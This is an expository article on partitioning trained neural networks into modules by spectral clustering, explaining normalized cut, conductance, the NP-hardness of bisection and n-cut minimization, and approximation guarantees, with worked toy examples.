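# Spectral clustering of neural network weights: why the best partition is hard to find and how close the relaxation comes

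## Neural networks as weighted graphs and the cost of a partition

Spectral clustering of neural network weights divides a trained neural network into groups of neurons that are strongly connected to one another and weakly connected to the rest. A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed function to the result. Training sets the weights, and even a small image classifier has several hundred thousand of them. The clustering method uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from those weights. It is fast but only approximate, and nobody knows a fast exact method for the underlying problem.

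People want such a division mainly to understand what a network does. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, point out that an analyst can inspect a modular system one module at a time and then combine the findings to explain the whole. This only works if the modules barely interact. If the neurons in one group take half of their input from a second group, an analyst can hardly describe the first without describing the second. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, applied spectral clustering to pretrained models and found the clusters "highly enmeshed", so they added a term to the training objective that encourages non-interacting clusters.

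Partitioning the graph assumes that neurons are the right things to group, which may be wrong. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and picked two tasks with no computation in common. They then looked for two parts of the network, one for each task, such that disabling either part spoils only its own task. In networks with the tanh activation function, sorting the neurons by how specialized they are scored 0.00 on their measure of this separation, and a search for a better assignment of neurons scored 0.08. Rotating the space of activations before splitting it raised the score to 0.37, and a more general linear map raised it to 0.47. The two computations were separable, but along directions that mix many neurons. No partition of the neurons can recover modules of that kind, so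 a network without a good partition may still be modular in this sense.

### From weights to a graph

A graph is a set of vertices with edges between some pairs of them, and in a weighted graph each edge has a number. Filan and colleagues build a weighted graph from a multilayer perceptron, the simplest type of network. Every neuron becomes a vertex, including the input pixels and the outputs. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the connection between them, so a strongly negative connection counts as much as a strongly positive one. The graph omits biases because each bias belongs to one neuron and an edge joins two. Pruning, which deletes small weights after training, sometimes leaves a neuron with no connections, and Filan and colleagues drop such neurons.

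Their standard perceptron takes images of 28 by 28 pixels and has four hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs. Its graph has 1,818 vertices and, before pruning, 399,872 edges. No edge connects two neurons in the same layer, so any group with strong internal connections has to span at least two layers.

Convolutional networks need a different construction. They slide small filters across an image, and each filter produces a map of responses called a channel. Because a filter applies the same weights at every position in the image, the natural vertex is the whole channel. The link from one channel to a channel in the next layer is a small grid of numbers, often three by three, and the edge weight is the grid's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A grid with entries 0.2 and −0.1 and seven zeros gives an edge of weight 0.3. Filan and colleagues also tried the L2 norm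 (the square root of the sum of squares) and got similar results. Where the network uses batch normalization, a step that rescales each channel, they apply the same rescaling to the weights. They leave out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end.

In both cases the graph depends only on the weights, not on which images the network receives or how active its neurons are on them.

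### Cut, volume, n-cut and conductance

Let A_ij be the weight of the edge between vertices i and j, or zero if there is none, and let V be the set of all vertices. Three sums do most of the work:

- degree of a vertex: d_i = Σ_j A_ij
- volume of a set of vertices X: vol(X) = Σ_{i in X} d_i
- weight between two sets X and Y: W(X, Y) = Σ_{i in X, j in Y} A_ij

The cut of a division into two sets is the total weight of the edges between them. The obvious way to find weakly connected groups is to find the division with the smallest cut, which is easy to compute. *A Simple Min Cut Algorithm* (Wagner and Stoer, 1994) does this in a series of nearly identical rounds, about as many as the graph has vertices. *Deterministic Near-Linear Time Minimum Cut in Weighted Graphs* (Henzinger, Li and colleagues, 2024) reduces the running time of a method without random choices to roughly the number of edges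 times a power of a logarithm.

The minimum cut is often useless. Suppose a toy network has five inputs and four hidden neurons. Inputs 1 and 2 each connect to hidden neurons 1 and 2, and inputs 3 and 4 each connect to hidden neurons 3 and 4, all with weight 3. These form two obvious blocks, P and Q, with two connections of weight 1 between them. Pruning has left input 5 with a single connection, of weight 1, to hidden neuron 4 in block Q.

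Separating P from the rest of the network cuts the two stray connections, at a cost of 2. Separating input 5 from everything else costs 1, so the minimum cut puts one pixel on one side and eight neurons on the other. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) reports that the minimum cut isolates a single vertex in many practical cases. This is partly because there are more possible edges between two large groups than between one vertex and the rest. In a graph of 100 vertices with an equal edge between every pair, removing one vertex cuts 99 edges and dividing the graph in half cuts 2,500. The connections between two large groups must therefore be much sparser than average for that division to have the lower cost.

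Shi and Malik, in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation* (2000), met the problem when they were dividing images into regions, and they proposed to measure each cut against the volume of the groups it creates. For k groups X_1, …, X_k, the normalized cut, or n-cut, is

n-cut(X_1, …, X_k) = Σ_i W(X_i, V∖X_i) / vol(X_i)

where V∖X_i stands for all vertices outside X_i. Each term is the share of a group's total edge weight that leaves the group. A group of one vertex has no internal edges, so its term is always exactly 1, however small its degree. That removes the advantage of snipping off single vertices. Multiplying every weight in the graph by the same constant leaves the n-cut unchanged, which is convenient for neural networks, whose weights can grow or shrink overall during training.

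Conductance is a close relative for a single set:

conductance(X) = W(X, V∖X) / min(vol(X), vol(V∖X))

With two groups, the conductance is the larger of the two terms in the n-cut, so the n-cut lies between the conductance and twice the conductance. A graph's Cheeger constant is the smallest conductance of any set of its nodes, and several guarantees for spectral methods are theorems about that constant.

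For the toy network, whose total volume is 54, the measures come out as follows.

| Division | Cut | Volumes | N-cut | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 5 / the rest | 1 | 1 and 53 | 1.019 | 1.000 |
| P / Q with input 5 | 2 | 26 and 28 | 0.148 | 0.077 |
| P with input 5 / Q | 3 | 27 and 27 | 0.222 | 0.111 |

Any other division splits one of the blocks, so it cuts at least two edges of weight 3 and has an n-cut of at least 0.44. The division a person would draw therefore has the lowest n-cut possible here, 0.148.

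Values for the same partition can differ by a factor of two between papers. Shi and Malik use the formula above, as do Filan and colleagues, but von Luxburg prints it with ½ in front of the sum.

### What an n-cut of 11 means

An n-cut of 0.148 is plainly low, but published values for real networks are often numbers like 7 or 10, which are hard to interpret on their own. Filan and colleagues explain the n-cut in terms of probability. Each edge has two ends, one at each of its vertices. If we pick one of the k groups uniformly at random, then pick an edge end attached to a vertex in that group with probability proportional to the edge's weight, the chance that the edge leaves the group is the n-cut divided by k. For the best division of the toy network, this is 0.148/2, or about 7 percent.

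The n-cut also describes how a walker behaves when moving along the edges at random, choosing heavier edges more often. For two groups, von Luxburg shows that if the walker's starting point follows the long-run distribution of the walk, the n-cut is the chance that a walker in the first group steps out of it, plus the same chance for the second. A low n-cut means that the walker seldom changes groups.

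The first reading also yields a yardstick. Suppose that a graph has no structure, so that the far end of an edge could be anywhere, and that someone splits the vertices at random into k groups of equal size. The far end then falls in the same group as the near end with probability 1/k, and in some other group with probability 1 − 1/k. Multiplying by k gives the cost:

n-cut ≈ k × (1 − 1/k) = k − 1

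A random balanced partition into 12 groups thus has an n-cut of about 11, and one into 4 groups about 3. The highest possible n-cut is k, which a partition reaches when every edge runs between groups. The estimate for random partitions changes little when the groups differ in size. A group with a fraction p of the total volume keeps about a fraction p of its edge weight inside, so it contributes about 1 − p to the n-cut. Since the fractions p add up to 1 over the k groups, the total is again about k − 1.

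Networks with random initial weights already score below k − 1, so a value below k − 1 isn't necessarily a result of training. For untrained networks divided into 12 clusters (k − 1 = 11), Filan and colleagues measured 10.2 to 10.4 for perceptrons, 10.90 to 10.95 for small convolutional networks with three convolutional layers, and 8.45 to 8.63 for a version of VGG-16, a much deeper convolutional network. An earlier version of their work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), reports 2.3 to 2.45 for untrained perceptrons divided into 4 clusters (k − 1 = 3).

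Part of the difference must come from the search, since an algorithm that looks for a low-cost partition will exploit chance patterns in the weights that a random partition ignores. The layers probably matter more. Suppose a network has twelve equally wide layers and all its weights are equal. Pair up neighbouring layers, and form each group from half of one layer and half of its partner. A neuron in the middle of the network sends half of its edge weight to the partner layer, and half of that stays in the group. The group therefore keeps a quarter of its weight inside, where a random group would keep a twelfth. Twelve such groups cost a little under 9, although the weights contain no pattern. This fits the low values for the deep VGG network and the values near 11 for the shallow one. It is also a reason to compare a trained network with shuffled networks, which are copies of it with the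 weights in each layer randomly rearranged, as Filan and colleagues do. The value k − 1 is still useful as the cost of a partition made with no knowledge of the graph.

### Hard problems and approximate answers

The n-cut corrects a flaw in the minimum cut, but nobody knows how to minimize it efficiently. The perceptron with 1,818 vertices can be divided into two groups in about 10^547 ways, far too many to try. Finding the minimum cut means searching the same divisions, yet computers do it quickly because the problem has structure that lets an algorithm skip nearly all of them. The number of divisions therefore does not explain why the n-cut is hard to minimize.

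Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a proposed solution is easy to check. "Does this graph have a partition into two groups with an n-cut of at most 0.2?" is such a question, because anyone given the partition can add up the weights. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is both NP-hard and in NP. Thousands of scheduling, routing and packing problems are NP-complete. Decades of work have produced no efficient algorithm for any of them, and most researchers believe none exists.

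To prove a new problem NP-hard, one uses a reduction, which translates every instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one so that solving the second solves the first. Shi and Malik print a reduction, due to Christos Papadimitriou, which proves that minimizing the n-cut is NP-hard, and its yes-or-no version NP-complete, even on graphs laid out as grids. If P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, no efficient algorithm can minimize the n-cut on every graph. The graph of a particular network may still be easy, as it was for the toy network, which took a few lines of arithmetic.

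When the best partition is too hard to find, some algorithms can still guarantee how far from optimal their answer can be. An algorithm has approximation factor α if, on every graph, the cost of the partition it returns is at most α times the minimum. For the toy network, a factor of 2 guarantees a cost of at most 0.296. If α grows with the number of vertices instead of staying constant, the guarantee is weaker on larger graphs. Von Luxburg notes that even approximating a balanced cut can be NP-hard.

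### Three numbers for one network

Spectral clustering avoids the hard problem by solving an easier one, in which a vertex need not belong wholly to one group. The solution consists of eigenvectors, and a further step, rounding, turns them back into a partition. So a single network with a single choice of k has three different costs attached to it. The relaxed value is the optimum of the easier problem, and no real partition can cost less. The optimal n-cut is the cost of the best partition. The third number is the n-cut of the spectral partition, the one that rounding produces. They always stand in the same order:

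relaxed value ≤ optimal n-cut ≤ n-cut of the spectral partition

The relaxation gap is the difference between the relaxation's lower bound and the minimum cost of any partition. The rounding loss is the difference between that minimum and the cost of the partition the algorithm returns. For a network of realistic size, a researcher can compute the lower bound and the returned partition's cost, but usually not the minimum. If the two computed values are close, the minimum is known to within a small range. If they are far apart, the relaxation or the rounding may be at fault, and a researcher can't tell which from these values alone. Filan and colleagues define a network's n-cut as the cost of the partition their algorithm returns, so their published values are upper bounds on the minimum. A published value of 10.3 means that a partition with that cost exists, though a lower-cost one may exist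 too.

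## Cutting a graph into equal parts

The n-cut is one way to stop the minimum cut from separating a single vertex from the rest of the graph. An older and cruder way is to fix the group sizes in advance and find the smallest cut among partitions whose groups all have the same number of vertices. With two groups, this is the minimum bisection problem, and the sides may differ by one if the number of vertices is odd. In the toy network of nine vertices, block P has four vertices, and block Q together with the stray input 5 has five. Separating them is an allowed bisection with a cut of 2. Cutting off input 5 alone is not allowed because it leaves groups of one and eight.

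Requiring parts of equal size is cruder than the n-cut because it counts vertices and ignores their volume. Of the 1,818 vertices in the standard perceptron, 784 are input pixels, and a pixel at the edge of the image counts as much as a strongly connected hidden neuron. The n-cut also needs its own hardness proof. But the equal-size problem is easier to analyse, and its hardness proofs are short enough to work through on small graphs.

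### From the largest cut to the smallest bisection

Garey, Johnson and Stockmeyer (1976) proved that the yes-or-no version of minimum bisection is NP-complete. They started from maximum cut, which looks like the opposite problem: deciding whether a graph whose edges all have weight 1 can be divided into two sets, of any sizes, so that at least K edges are cut. They first showed that maximum cut is NP-complete by translating logical formulas into graphs. Each formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. They replaced each clause with ten shorter ones, of which seven can hold if the original clause is true and at most six if it is false. Then they turned the shorter clauses into edges.

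The step from maximum cut to minimum bisection takes a graph with n vertices and does three things:

1. Add n new vertices with no edges.
2. Replace the result with its complement, which has an edge wherever there was none and no edge wherever there was one.
3. Ask whether this new graph has a bisection that cuts at most n² − K edges.

The added vertices have no edges at first, so they can make the two sides of any division equal in size without changing its cut. A bisection of the 2n vertices separates n × n pairs, and each pair has an edge in exactly one of the padded graph and its complement. The two cuts therefore add up to n², so a bisection with a large cut in the padded graph has a small cut in the complement.

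For example, a star with four vertices has a hub joined to three leaves. Its largest cut separates the hub from the leaves and cuts 3 edges. Here n is 4, so the new graph has eight vertices, and every bisection of it separates 16 pairs of vertices.

| Star vertices on each side | Added vertices on each side | Edges cut in the star | Edges cut in the new graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| hub / three leaves | 3 / 1 | 3 | 13 |
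| hub and one leaf / two leaves | 2 / 2 | 2 | 14 |
| hub and two leaves / one leaf | 1 / 3 | 1 | 15 |
| all four / none | 0 / 4 | 0 | 16 |

These are all the cases, apart from the choice of leaves. The minimum bisection cuts 13 edges, so the star's largest cut has 16 − 13 = 3 edges. The padding matters because dividing the star itself evenly cuts only 2 edges.

The three steps used on the star work on every graph and take very little time. A fast algorithm for minimum bisection would therefore solve maximum cut quickly, and with it every problem in NP. The lecture slides *MAX BISECTION* (2011) give the same proof in two stages, first the padding and then the complement. In the version by Garey and colleagues, two named vertices must also be on opposite sides. They point out that this version can be solved in polynomial time without the size condition, so the difficulty comes from requiring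 equal halves. The problem stays NP-hard even on sparse graphs where every vertex has exactly three edges, according to *A (probably) optimal algorithm for Bisection on bounded-treewidth graphs* (2020).

### Why counting the bisections proves nothing

There are about 2.9 × 10^75 ways to divide 256 neurons into two groups of 128. As with the n-cut, this number is not evidence that the problem is hard, because the minimum cut problem, which doesn't restrict group sizes, has about twenty times as many possible divisions and can still be solved efficiently.

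How hard it is to search the same number of bisections also depends on the graph. If the 256 neurons form a tree, meaning a connected graph without loops, an algorithm can find the minimum bisection by working from the leaves up to a root, which can be any vertex. For each vertex v, it keeps a table that lists, for each number s, the smallest cut of v's branch (v and everything below it) that puts exactly s vertices on v's side. When the algorithm attaches a branch to its parent, the top of the branch either joins the parent's side, which adds nothing to the cut, or goes to the other side, which adds the weight of the connecting edge. No table has more than 256 entries, so attaching a branch takes at most about 256² combinations. The tree has 255 edges, so the whole computation needs fewer than 17 million of these steps. The root's entry for s = 128 is the weight of the minimum bisection.

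This technique, dynamic programming, also works on graphs that resemble trees. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and the running time grows roughly as 2 to the power of the treewidth. Two fully connected layers of 256 neurons have a treewidth of 256, which makes the technique impractical for them.

The problem also becomes tractable if the best cut is small. *Single-Exponential FPT Algorithms for Minimum Bisection and Matching Cut* (Kumabe, 2026) and, independently, *Counting over Unbreakable Decompositions* (Anand, Kipouridis and Węgrzycki, 2026) give exact algorithms that run in time 2^O(c) times a polynomial in the number of vertices, where c is the number of edges cut. Each additional cut edge therefore multiplies the time by at most a constant. In the best earlier bound, the first factor was 2^O(c log c). Both algorithms count the bisections of each cut size instead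 of recording only the smallest, because a count can be subtracted after it is added, but taking a minimum can't be undone. In theory, this makes it feasible to bisect a large graph whose halves are joined by few edges, but not a dense network. With two fully connected layers of 256 neurons each, every bisection cuts at least 32,768 edges.

Kumabe also proved that no algorithm can bring the exponent substantially below c if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is that deciding whether a formula with three-part clauses can be satisfied takes exponential time. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have each claimed to refute it in a draft with a formalization in the proof language Lean, and that nobody has independently validated either claim. Even if a refutation is correct, bisection is still NP-hard, and P and NP could still differ.

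A problem that is hard in the worst case can also be easy in typical cases. In *New Abilities and Limitations of Spectral Graph Bisection*, Schuster and Liśkiewicz (2017) studied how an algorithm by Ravi Boppana performs on random graphs with a hidden bisection. In these graphs, n vertices are divided at random into halves, and each pair is joined with probability p if both vertices are in the same half and with a smaller probability q if they are not. Boppana's algorithm uses eigenvalues to compute a lower bound on the number of edges that any bisection must cut, and then constructs a bisection. If that bisection cuts exactly as many edges as the lower bound, it is optimal. Otherwise, the algorithm reports failure. The algorithm succeeds with high probability when p − q is at least a certain constant times √(p ln n / n). Schuster and Liśkiewicz proved that it fails with high probability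 when p − q is of a smaller order than this.

### Approximating the best bisection

For general graphs, fast algorithms can guarantee a factor that grows slowly with the number of vertices, n. The first non-trivial guarantee, by Saran and Vazirani, was n/2. Feige and Krauthgamer later reached O(log² n), meaning at most a constant times log² n. In 2008 Harald Räcke reached O(log n), which Anand and colleagues still give as the best factor in 2026. For 256 neurons, with logarithms to base 2 and the constants left out, these factors are 128, 64 and 8.

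Räcke's method replaces the graph with a collection of trees whose leaves are the graph's vertices. *Threshold Minimum Cut with Terminal Quotas* (2026) summarizes the two properties that make this work: every cut has at least as much weight in each tree as in the graph, and its average weight over the trees is at most O(log n) times its weight in the graph. In at least one tree, therefore, the weight of the graph's best bisection grows by a factor of at most O(log n). The algorithm uses dynamic programming to find the minimum-weight bisection of each tree's leaves, then keeps the best result. Since a bisection has no more weight in the graph than in a tree, the result is within a factor of O(log n) of the optimum. Both halves have exactly n/2 vertices, as *Logarithmic Embeddings into Probabilistic Spanning Trees for Distances and Capacities* (2026) confirms.

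Subhash Khot showed that no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to a factor of 1 on every graph, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. His theorem does not rule out a constant factor such as 2 or 10, but nobody has found an algorithm that achieves one. For dense graphs, in which every vertex has edges to at least a fixed share of the others, Arora, Karger and Karpinski got arbitrarily close to 1.

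A logarithmic factor is a weak guarantee for a network without sharp divisions. A random bisection of 256 neurons already cuts about half of the total edge weight. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the factor would be log₂ 256 = 8, and a random bisection would also meet the guarantee unless the best bisection cut less than about 6 percent of the weight.

Allowing unequal sides improves the factor to O(√log n), through an algorithm by Arora, Rao and Vazirani. *Approximation of Spanning Tree Congestion using Hereditary Bisection* (2024) states one form of the result. A polynomial-time algorithm can find a cut with at most three quarters of the vertices on either side, whose size is within a factor of O(√log n) of the smallest cut with at most two thirds on either side. Part of the improvement comes from an easier task, since the returned cut may be less balanced than the cuts it is compared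 with. *Fast Approximation Algorithms for Balanced Edge and Vertex Separators* (2026) focuses on speed and achieves a factor between O(√log n) and O(log n), depending on a chosen parameter.

### Many groups and a puzzle with six numbers

Even these weak guarantees disappear when the graph must be cut into many groups of exactly equal size. Andreev and Räcke proved in *Balanced Graph Partitioning* that no polynomial-time algorithm for this problem has any finite approximation factor, unless P = NP. The proof uses a number puzzle called 3-PARTITION. The input is a target S and 3k whole numbers that add up to kS, each strictly between S/4 and S/2. The task is to decide whether the numbers can be split into k triples that each add up to S.

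With k = 2 and S = 20, the numbers 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 have the solution 6 + 6 + 8 and 6 + 7 + 7. The numbers 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 9 also add up to 40, but they have no solution because any triple containing the 9 adds up to at least 21.

Each puzzle becomes a graph with a separate cluster for each number. A cluster has as many vertices as its number, with an edge between every pair, and no edges connect different clusters. Both puzzles give a graph of 40 vertices, to be split into two groups of 20. A partition that cuts no edges must keep every cluster whole. Each cluster has more than 5 and fewer than 10 vertices. Two clusters are therefore too few to fill a group and four are too many, so each group must contain exactly three. A balanced partition that cuts no edges exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

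The optimal cut for the first puzzle is 0 edges. The second requires splitting a cluster, because whole clusters of 9, 6 and 6 vertices cannot form groups of 10 and 11, the most equal sizes possible. Moving one vertex from a cluster of six to the group containing the cluster of nine gives those sizes and cuts five edges. No balanced partition cuts fewer, because splitting a cluster of six or more always cuts at least five edges.

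Suppose an algorithm has an approximation factor of a million. On the first graph, it must return a partition with a cut of 0, because a million times 0 is 0. On the second, it returns a partition with a cut of at least 5. We can tell from its output whether the puzzle has a solution, so the algorithm solves an NP-complete problem. The same argument works for any finite factor.

This translation is fast only if the numbers are small, since a 30-digit number would need a cluster of about 10^30 vertices. 3-PARTITION remains NP-complete even when the numbers are at most polynomial in the length of the input, so the proof needs only small numbers.

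Andreev and Räcke's theorem also requires that the number of groups be free to grow with the graph. A puzzle with two groups is easy to solve by going through the clusters one at a time and keeping a list of the group sizes that some selection of them can reach. With k groups, the list has to track k − 1 sizes. For twelve groups of 20 vertices it could have around 20^11, or 2 × 10^14, entries, but for any fixed k its length is polynomial in the size of the graph. Andreev and Räcke state the theorem for "k ≥ 3", and *Balanced Partitioning for Optimizing Big Graph Computation* (2024) repeats it for any such k. Read literally, that is too strong, since Andreev and Räcke explain that the result is about values of k that are not constant. They also cite an algorithm with an approximation factor of O(log^1.5 n) whose running time is exponential in k. The theorem therefore does not cover a study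 that always divides its networks into 12 clusters, although such an algorithm may still be too slow in practice at k = 12.

*Fast Balanced Partitioning is Hard* (2011) points out that the reduction relies on a disconnected graph, so the hardness result might not apply to the many graphs of interest that are connected. But when edges have weights, connecting the clusters makes the problem little easier. Suppose five edges of weight 0.001 link the six clusters in a chain. The first puzzle now has a balanced partition that cuts a total weight of at most 0.005, while every balanced partition for the second still cuts at least 5. An algorithm with any approximation factor below 1,000 would still distinguish the two, and lighter links rule out larger factors. The weight graph of a trained network can have many such low-weight edges.

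### Groups of nearly equal size

Allowing each group a small tolerance in size, up to (1 + ε)n/k vertices with ε = 0.05, removes this obstacle. In the second puzzle a group may then hold 21 vertices, so the clusters of 9, 6 and 6 fit together and the cut is 0. Both puzzles then have partitions with a cut of 0, and an algorithm can return them without revealing which puzzle has an exact solution. The usual guarantee compares the cut of the slightly uneven partition with that of the best exactly even one, so the returned partition can have the smaller cut, as it does in the second puzzle (0 against 5).

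Andreev and Räcke gave a polynomial-time algorithm with a factor of O(log^1.5 n / ε²) for any fixed ε above zero. It splits the graph in two, then keeps splitting each part down to single vertices, using the O(√log n) method for each split. This produces a tree of nested pieces with about log n levels. The algorithm then selects pieces from the tree and packs them into k groups. In the analysis, each edge cut by the best partition may add about √log n to the bound on cut edges at every level, which gives log^1.5 n over all the levels.

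The tolerance makes the pieces easier to pack. Andreev and Räcke round the size of each piece up to a power of 1 + ε/2, which leaves few enough different sizes for dynamic programming to check which combinations fit. With no tolerance, they could not round the sizes, and the packing would be as hard as 3-PARTITION.

Later work lowered the factor to O(log n), with no dependence on ε, by decomposing the graph into trees as Räcke had done for bisection. A tolerance of 5 percent makes very little difference to an analyst who wants twelve groups from the perceptron's 1,818 neurons, because the largest group may have 159 neurons instead of 152.

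## Minimizing the normalized cut: a reduction from dividing numbers

The n-cut places no limit on the size of the groups, so the hardness of minimum bisection does not automatically carry over to it. But the n-cut does favour groups of equal volume, and this preference is enough for a hardness proof. For two groups X and Y, its two terms add up to

n-cut(X, Y) = W(X, Y) × vol(V) / (vol(X) × vol(Y))

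Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so among partitions that cut the same weight, the one with the most equal volumes has the lowest n-cut. Papadimitriou's proof, which Shi and Malik print in their appendix, builds a graph in which the partitions that could have the lowest n-cut all cut the same weight and differ only in their volumes. Those volumes depend on how one divides a list of whole numbers into two sets.

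The number problem, called PARTITION, is to decide whether n positive whole numbers x_1, …, x_n that add up to 2h have a subset that adds up to h. The list 1, 2, 3 has the solution 3 = 1 + 2. The list 1, 1, 1, 5 has no solution, because 5 is more than half of the total, 8. PARTITION is NP-complete.

### A grid with three columns

The graph lies on a grid, so each vertex has edges only to its direct neighbours. It has four types of edges:

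- Heavy edges of weight M hold the left column together, and an equal number hold the right column together. There are 2(n + 1) of them on each side, and M is larger than 2h².
- The middle column contains n separate edges, one for each number, with weights x_1, …, x_n.
- Light edges of weight a, where a is less than 1/n, tie both ends of every middle edge to both outer columns. Each middle edge thus has two light edges leading left and two leading right.
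- Two more edges, of weight na each, run between the left side and the right side.

Suppose a partition separates the two outer columns and cuts no middle edge. Each middle edge then joins the left or the right group, and either way the partition cuts the two light edges that lead to the other side. These light edges add 2an to the cut in total, and the two edges of weight na add another 2an, so the cut is always 4an. The volumes depend on which group each middle edge joins, because the edge adds 2x_i to the volume of that group. The two volumes are as equal as possible when the numbers on the two sides have the same sum.

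For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, take M = 20 and a = 0.1. The heavy edges weigh 320 in total, the middle edges 6 and the rest 1.8. Shi and Malik call half of the total edge weight c, which is 163.9 here. Every partition in the table cuts edges with a total weight of 1.2.

| Numbers on each side | Volumes | N-cut | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 1, 2 | 327.6 and 328.0 | 0.00732154 | – |
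| 2 / 1, 3 | 325.6 and 330.0 | 0.00732187 | 0.0045% |
| 1 / 2, 3 | 323.6 and 332.0 | 0.00732274 | 0.016% |
| none / 1, 2, 3 | 321.2 and 334.4 | 0.00732451 | 0.041% |

All other partitions have a much higher n-cut. A partition that cuts weight w has an n-cut of at least w/c, with equality when the volumes are equal. Cutting a single heavy edge therefore gives an n-cut of at least 20/163.9, or 0.12. Separating the columns and also cutting a middle edge raises the cut from 1.2 to at least 2.2 and the n-cut to at least 0.013. The other possibility is to leave the columns together and split off a group of middle edges. The group with the lowest n-cut is then the edge of weight 3, which has a cut of 0.4, a volume of 6.4 and an n-cut of 0.063. The heavy edges also give the outer columns so much volume that separating the columns yields a lower n-cut than splitting off a small group in the middle.

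Shi and Malik ask whether the graph has a partition with an n-cut below 4an/(c − 1/c). In the example, this threshold is 0.00732181, just above the n-cut of the equal split and just below that of the next-best split. An efficient algorithm for the minimum n-cut would answer this question for any list of numbers, and so would solve PARTITION.

Papadimitriou's graph could be the weight graph of a neural network. Daneshgar and Javadi observe in *On Complexity of Isoperimetric Problems on Trees* that the graph is bipartite, meaning that its vertices form two sets and every edge runs from one set to the other. The weight graph of a network with a single layer of connections has the same form, with the inputs in one set and the outputs in the other. Pruning can account for the edges missing between the two sets.

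The proof does not show that a nearly optimal partition is hard to find. In the example, an algorithm that ignores the numbers and puts every middle edge on the left gets a normalized cut within 0.05 percent of the minimum, and increasing M makes the difference even smaller. The hard part is distinguishing the best partition from others with almost exactly the same normalized cut, and a difference of a few parts in 100,000 would not matter to anyone analyzing a neural network.

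### A gap in the printed proof

The threshold needs a small correction. If the two volumes are 2c + 2d and 2c − 2d, the n-cut is

n-cut = 4anc / (c² − d²), with d = (s − h) + an(2f − 1)

where s is the sum of the numbers on one side and f is the share of the middle edges on that side. The term s − h measures how unevenly the partition divides the numbers. The other term comes from the light edges, which add slightly more volume to the side with more middle edges.

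Shi and Malik include the light edges when they calculate the n-cut of an equal split, but leave them out for unequal splits. They assume that d is at least 1 in absolute value for an unequal split, because s and h are whole numbers. But the light edges can offset part of the difference between s and h. For example, the list 1, 1, 1, 5 can be split with the 5 on one side and the three 1s on the other. The side with the 5 has s − h = 1 but only a quarter of the middle edges, so d = 1 − an/2, which is less than 1. The n-cut is then below the printed threshold for every allowed value of a, although the list has no equal split.

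Choosing a so that an is at most 1/2 and lowering the threshold to 4anc/(c² − 1/4) closes the gap, so the theorem still holds. An equal split has middle edges on both sides, so its d is smaller than 1/2 in absolute value and its n-cut is below the new threshold. In an unequal split, the numbers contribute at least 1 to the imbalance and the light edges can reduce it by at most 1/2, so the n-cut is at or above the threshold. The other types of partition still have larger n-cuts whenever h is at least 2, and the only lists with h = 1 are "2" and "1, 1". In the example with 1, 2 and 3, the corrected threshold is 0.00732161, which still separates the first two rows of the table.

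### Hardness that depends on large numbers

PARTITION is easy when the numbers are small, because we can list all reachable sums, as in the two-group version of 3-PARTITION. If each number has at most seven digits, the list for n numbers has at most about n × 10^7 entries. With 30-digit numbers, the list could exceed any computer's memory, even though the numbers themselves would fit on a page.

A problem is weakly NP-hard if its hardness proof needs numbers like these, whose values grow exponentially with their number of digits. It is strongly NP-hard if, like 3-PARTITION, it remains hard even when all the numbers are bounded by a polynomial in the input length. Papadimitriou's reduction starts from PARTITION, so it proves only weak hardness. A proof of strong hardness would be more relevant to trained networks, which often store their weights with about seven significant digits.

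A reduction from PARTITION can't avoid large weights by replacing each weighted edge with parallel edges of weight 1, such as five for an edge of weight 5, because the number of parallel edges could be exponentially large. *Network Clustering via Maximizing Modularity* (2016), which studies another measure of how well a graph divides into groups, explains this problem and starts instead from maximum cut, which involves no large numbers.

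Šíma and Schaeffer (2008), in *On the NP-Completeness of Some Graph Cluster Measures*, proved that the minimum conductance problem is NP-complete for unweighted graphs. Many publications had already called the problem NP-complete, but they could not find an explicit proof for this case and noted that Papadimitriou's proof does not cover it. Their proof takes a graph with n vertices, each with exactly three edges, and forms two copies of its complement. It then joins every vertex in one copy to every vertex in the other, so all 2n vertices have degree 2n − 4.

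Let A be any set of vertices in the original graph. Take the vertices of A from the first copy and all the other vertices from the second. The resulting set always has n vertices and exactly half of the total volume. As in the proof for minimum bisection, the complement turns a large cut into a small one. Here both copies contribute, and the conductance of the set is

(n² − 2 × cut(A)) / (n(2n − 4))

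For example, a graph of four vertices with an edge between every pair has a largest cut of 4 edges. Its complement has no edges, so the new graph has only the 16 edges between the copies. The formula gives a conductance of (16 − 8)/16 = 0.5. Šíma and Schaeffer prove that no set in the new graph has a lower conductance than the one built from a largest cut, so an efficient algorithm for conductance would find the size of the largest cut. The graph has no weights, so the hardness of conductance cannot come from large numbers. The theorem does not directly cover the n-cut.

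### Trees

In a tree, dynamic programming finds the minimum bisection quickly, and the best n-cut into two groups is even easier to find. If one side of a partition consists of several disconnected pieces, splitting off just one of them always gives a lower n-cut. Both sides of the best partition are therefore connected. In a tree, this means that the partition cuts a single edge, so a tree with 1,000 vertices has only 999 candidates.

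The problem becomes hard again with many groups. Daneshgar and Javadi study trees whose vertices have their own weights, and divide the edge weight leaving each group by the total vertex weight inside it. They prove that minimizing the mean of these ratios over k groups is NP-complete on weighted trees when k is part of the input. If the vertex weights were the degrees, this mean would be the n-cut divided by k.

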